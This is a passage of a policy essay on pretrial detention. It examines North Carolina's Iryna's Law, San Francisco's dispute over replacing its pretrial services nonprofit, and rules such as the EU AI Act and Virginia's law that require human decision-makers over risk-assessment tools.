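North Carolina's legislators responded with Iryna's Law. The Senate passed it on 22 September and the House passed it the next day by 81 votes to 31, according to the Carolina Journal. Its main rules on release took effect in December 2025. They abolish release on a written promise and create a presumption against releasing anyone charged with a violent offence. A magistrate or judge who authorises release in such a case must require a secured bond or house arrest. The same conditions apply to anyone with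 three or more convictions above the most minor level in the past ten years.

In both kinds of case, the official must also write down why the conditions are appropriate. Under the North Carolina General Assembly's *H307* (2025), a magistrate who fails to do so can be suspended or removed, but not removed for a first failure.

Requiring reasons from the person who decides is a good idea, and people would have learned more from Stokes's written reasons than from the argument about her. But magistrates must write these findings only when they authorise release, not when they refuse it, even on a violent charge. Officials already had reason to fear releases more than detentions, and now releases also bring extra paperwork and a threat to their jobs. Bromell (2026), in *Iryna's Law and Pretrial Release*, adds that it is unclear whether missing findings would entitle the defendant or the state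 to any remedy. The law also punishes magistrates for omitting the findings, not for writing bad ones, so a cautious magistrate could copy the same safe paragraph from case to case.

The new rules might not have kept Brown in jail. Misusing 911 isn't a violent offence under the law, so if he didn't have the three convictions, a magistrate could have released him on an unsecured bond, which requires no payment in advance. Two other provisions seem to address the problem more directly. Officers must now tell the magistrate about worrying behaviour they have seen. A magistrate with reasonable grounds to think a defendant dangerous will also have to order a mental health examination, but legislators delayed that requirement until December 2026.

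The burden will fall on many people who have nothing to do with the case. WFAE (2025) reported that Wiggins expected more secured bonds and longer jail stays. Mecklenburg's 2014 reforms had moved in the opposite direction. According to Smith's summary, six months after the reforms, jails initially held 63% of defendants instead of a predicted 73%, while the share charged with new violent felonies rose by half a percentage point. Taken at face value, that is about 20 fewer people jailed for each additional person charged with a violent felony. Redcross and colleagues found no evidence of a real increase in new charges, so the true ratio may be higher. Reversing the policy may not exactly reverse these effects. Still, anyone drafting the law had to decide how many such detentions are justified to prevent one violent crime, and the legislature's two days of votes left little time to discuss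 it.

### San Francisco changes who fills in the form

In May 2026, San Francisco's court announced that it would drop the Pretrial Diversion Project, the nonprofit whose faulty score preceded Mims's release, and give its work to the city's Adult Probation Department. The work includes completing the PSA and supervising people after release.

The San Francisco Superior Court (2026) accused the nonprofit of refusing to hand over financial records and of sending inaccurate, late or unclear reports on the people it supervised. Some reports listed a person as having stopped checking in when he had met every requirement, which could have put him back in jail. The court had asked for the staff who knew each client to sign the reports, but the chief executive signed them all, so judges could not question anyone with first-hand knowledge. Probation officers sign their own reports and answer questions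 about them.

This complaint bears more directly on the test than any of the court's others. When a chief executive signs the form, the judge knows whom to blame but still can't tell who could explain the answers. If the officer who read the rap sheet signs it, the judge can ask her why she answered "no" to a question about prior jail terms.

The nonprofit disputed the accusations. Its chief executive, David Mauroff, called probation's plan "an exact duplication of our services at a much higher cost", according to Briefly's *As Lurie calls for budget cuts, S.F. probation seeks $12M for service*. The city was paying the nonprofit about $8 million a year, and probation wanted $12.7 million. Mission Local reported that lawyers, advocates and sheriff's deputies supported the nonprofit. The sheriff's office, which had reviewed the nonprofit's work, also said the nonprofit had provided the requested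 materials without delay.

The evidence about accuracy doesn't settle the dispute. The sheriff's staff checked a sample of 22 assessments and found 98% accuracy, above the goal of 85%. They also read eight progress reports, which covered only four clients. San Francisco Superior Court replied that a sample of 22 has a margin of error of 20 to 21 percentage points. That margin applies to a result near 50%, while for one near 98% the usual formula gives about six points, which would still leave room for several hundred faulty assessments a year. The court was right that the sample was too small, which is a reason to check more assessments but doesn't show that they are faulty.

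The court's figures also don't show that probation will do better. Vân Neely (2026), in *New data complicates decision to replace SF pretrial services*, reports that the court found the nonprofit's clients were rearrested at a similar rate to people in an earlier state pilot run by probation departments. The court also promised stable funding at a time when CPOC, the association of California's chief probation officers, was protesting the governor's proposal to cut state pretrial money by $20 million.

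By late September, the nonprofit had mostly stopped taking new clients and nobody was ready to take over, according to *S.F.'s trailblazing pretrial program is closing. Its replacement isn't ready* (Solinsky Duryea, 2026). In October, the court posted a public notice about changes in pretrial supervision. A court that ends a contract because bad reports are getting people jailed is also accountable for what happens to defendants until someone else can write reliable reports.

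### Rules that keep a human in charge

The European Union's AI Act is meant to settle such matters before a system reaches a courtroom. It classes as high-risk any AI that helps a judge research facts or law, or apply the law to a case, as well as many tools that help police and similar authorities assess the risk of reoffending. It also bans predicting crime from a person's profile or personality alone. The Act does not govern American bail hearings, but it shows what a legislature can require.

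The maker of a high-risk system must test it, examine its data for bias, keep technical records and explain its limits to the people who will use it. The system must keep logs. The court or agency using the system must assign trained people who have the authority to overrule it and understand the danger of trusting it too much. Public bodies must assess the effects on people's rights before using the system. Anyone seriously affected by a decision can ask for a clear explanation of the system's role in it.

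On paper, the Act does well on the test, because the maker must tell the court what it knows and the court must tell the defendant. But The National Law Review reported in July that the EU had amended the Act, delaying the duties for systems like these from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The Act also might not cover a tool like the PSA. Its definition of AI excludes programs that only carry out rules written by people, and a fixed table of points comes close to that, even though its developers derived the points from data. If the Act doesn't cover such tools, a county in Europe could use a simple score when deciding whom to jail, with fewer safeguards than it would need for a program that summarises case law.

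Several courts and legislatures have adopted shorter rules. Delaware's supreme court told judges and staff in 2024 that they may not delegate decisions to generative AI. In 2025, the High Court of Kerala, in India, barred trial judges from using AI to reach any finding or judgment. These rules would stop a judge from letting a language model decide whether to release Tobin, but they would not have helped him in his actual case, because a human made every decision.

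Virginia's 2025 law requires a human official to make every decision about pretrial detention or release, whatever an AI tool recommends. On its own, this is the kind of clause Green criticised for reassuring people without showing that the human catches mistakes. But the law also leaves the use of a recommendation open to any challenge otherwise legally allowed. A defence lawyer can therefore object to a score before the judge relies on it, provided the lawyer has seen the answers behind it and had time to check them.
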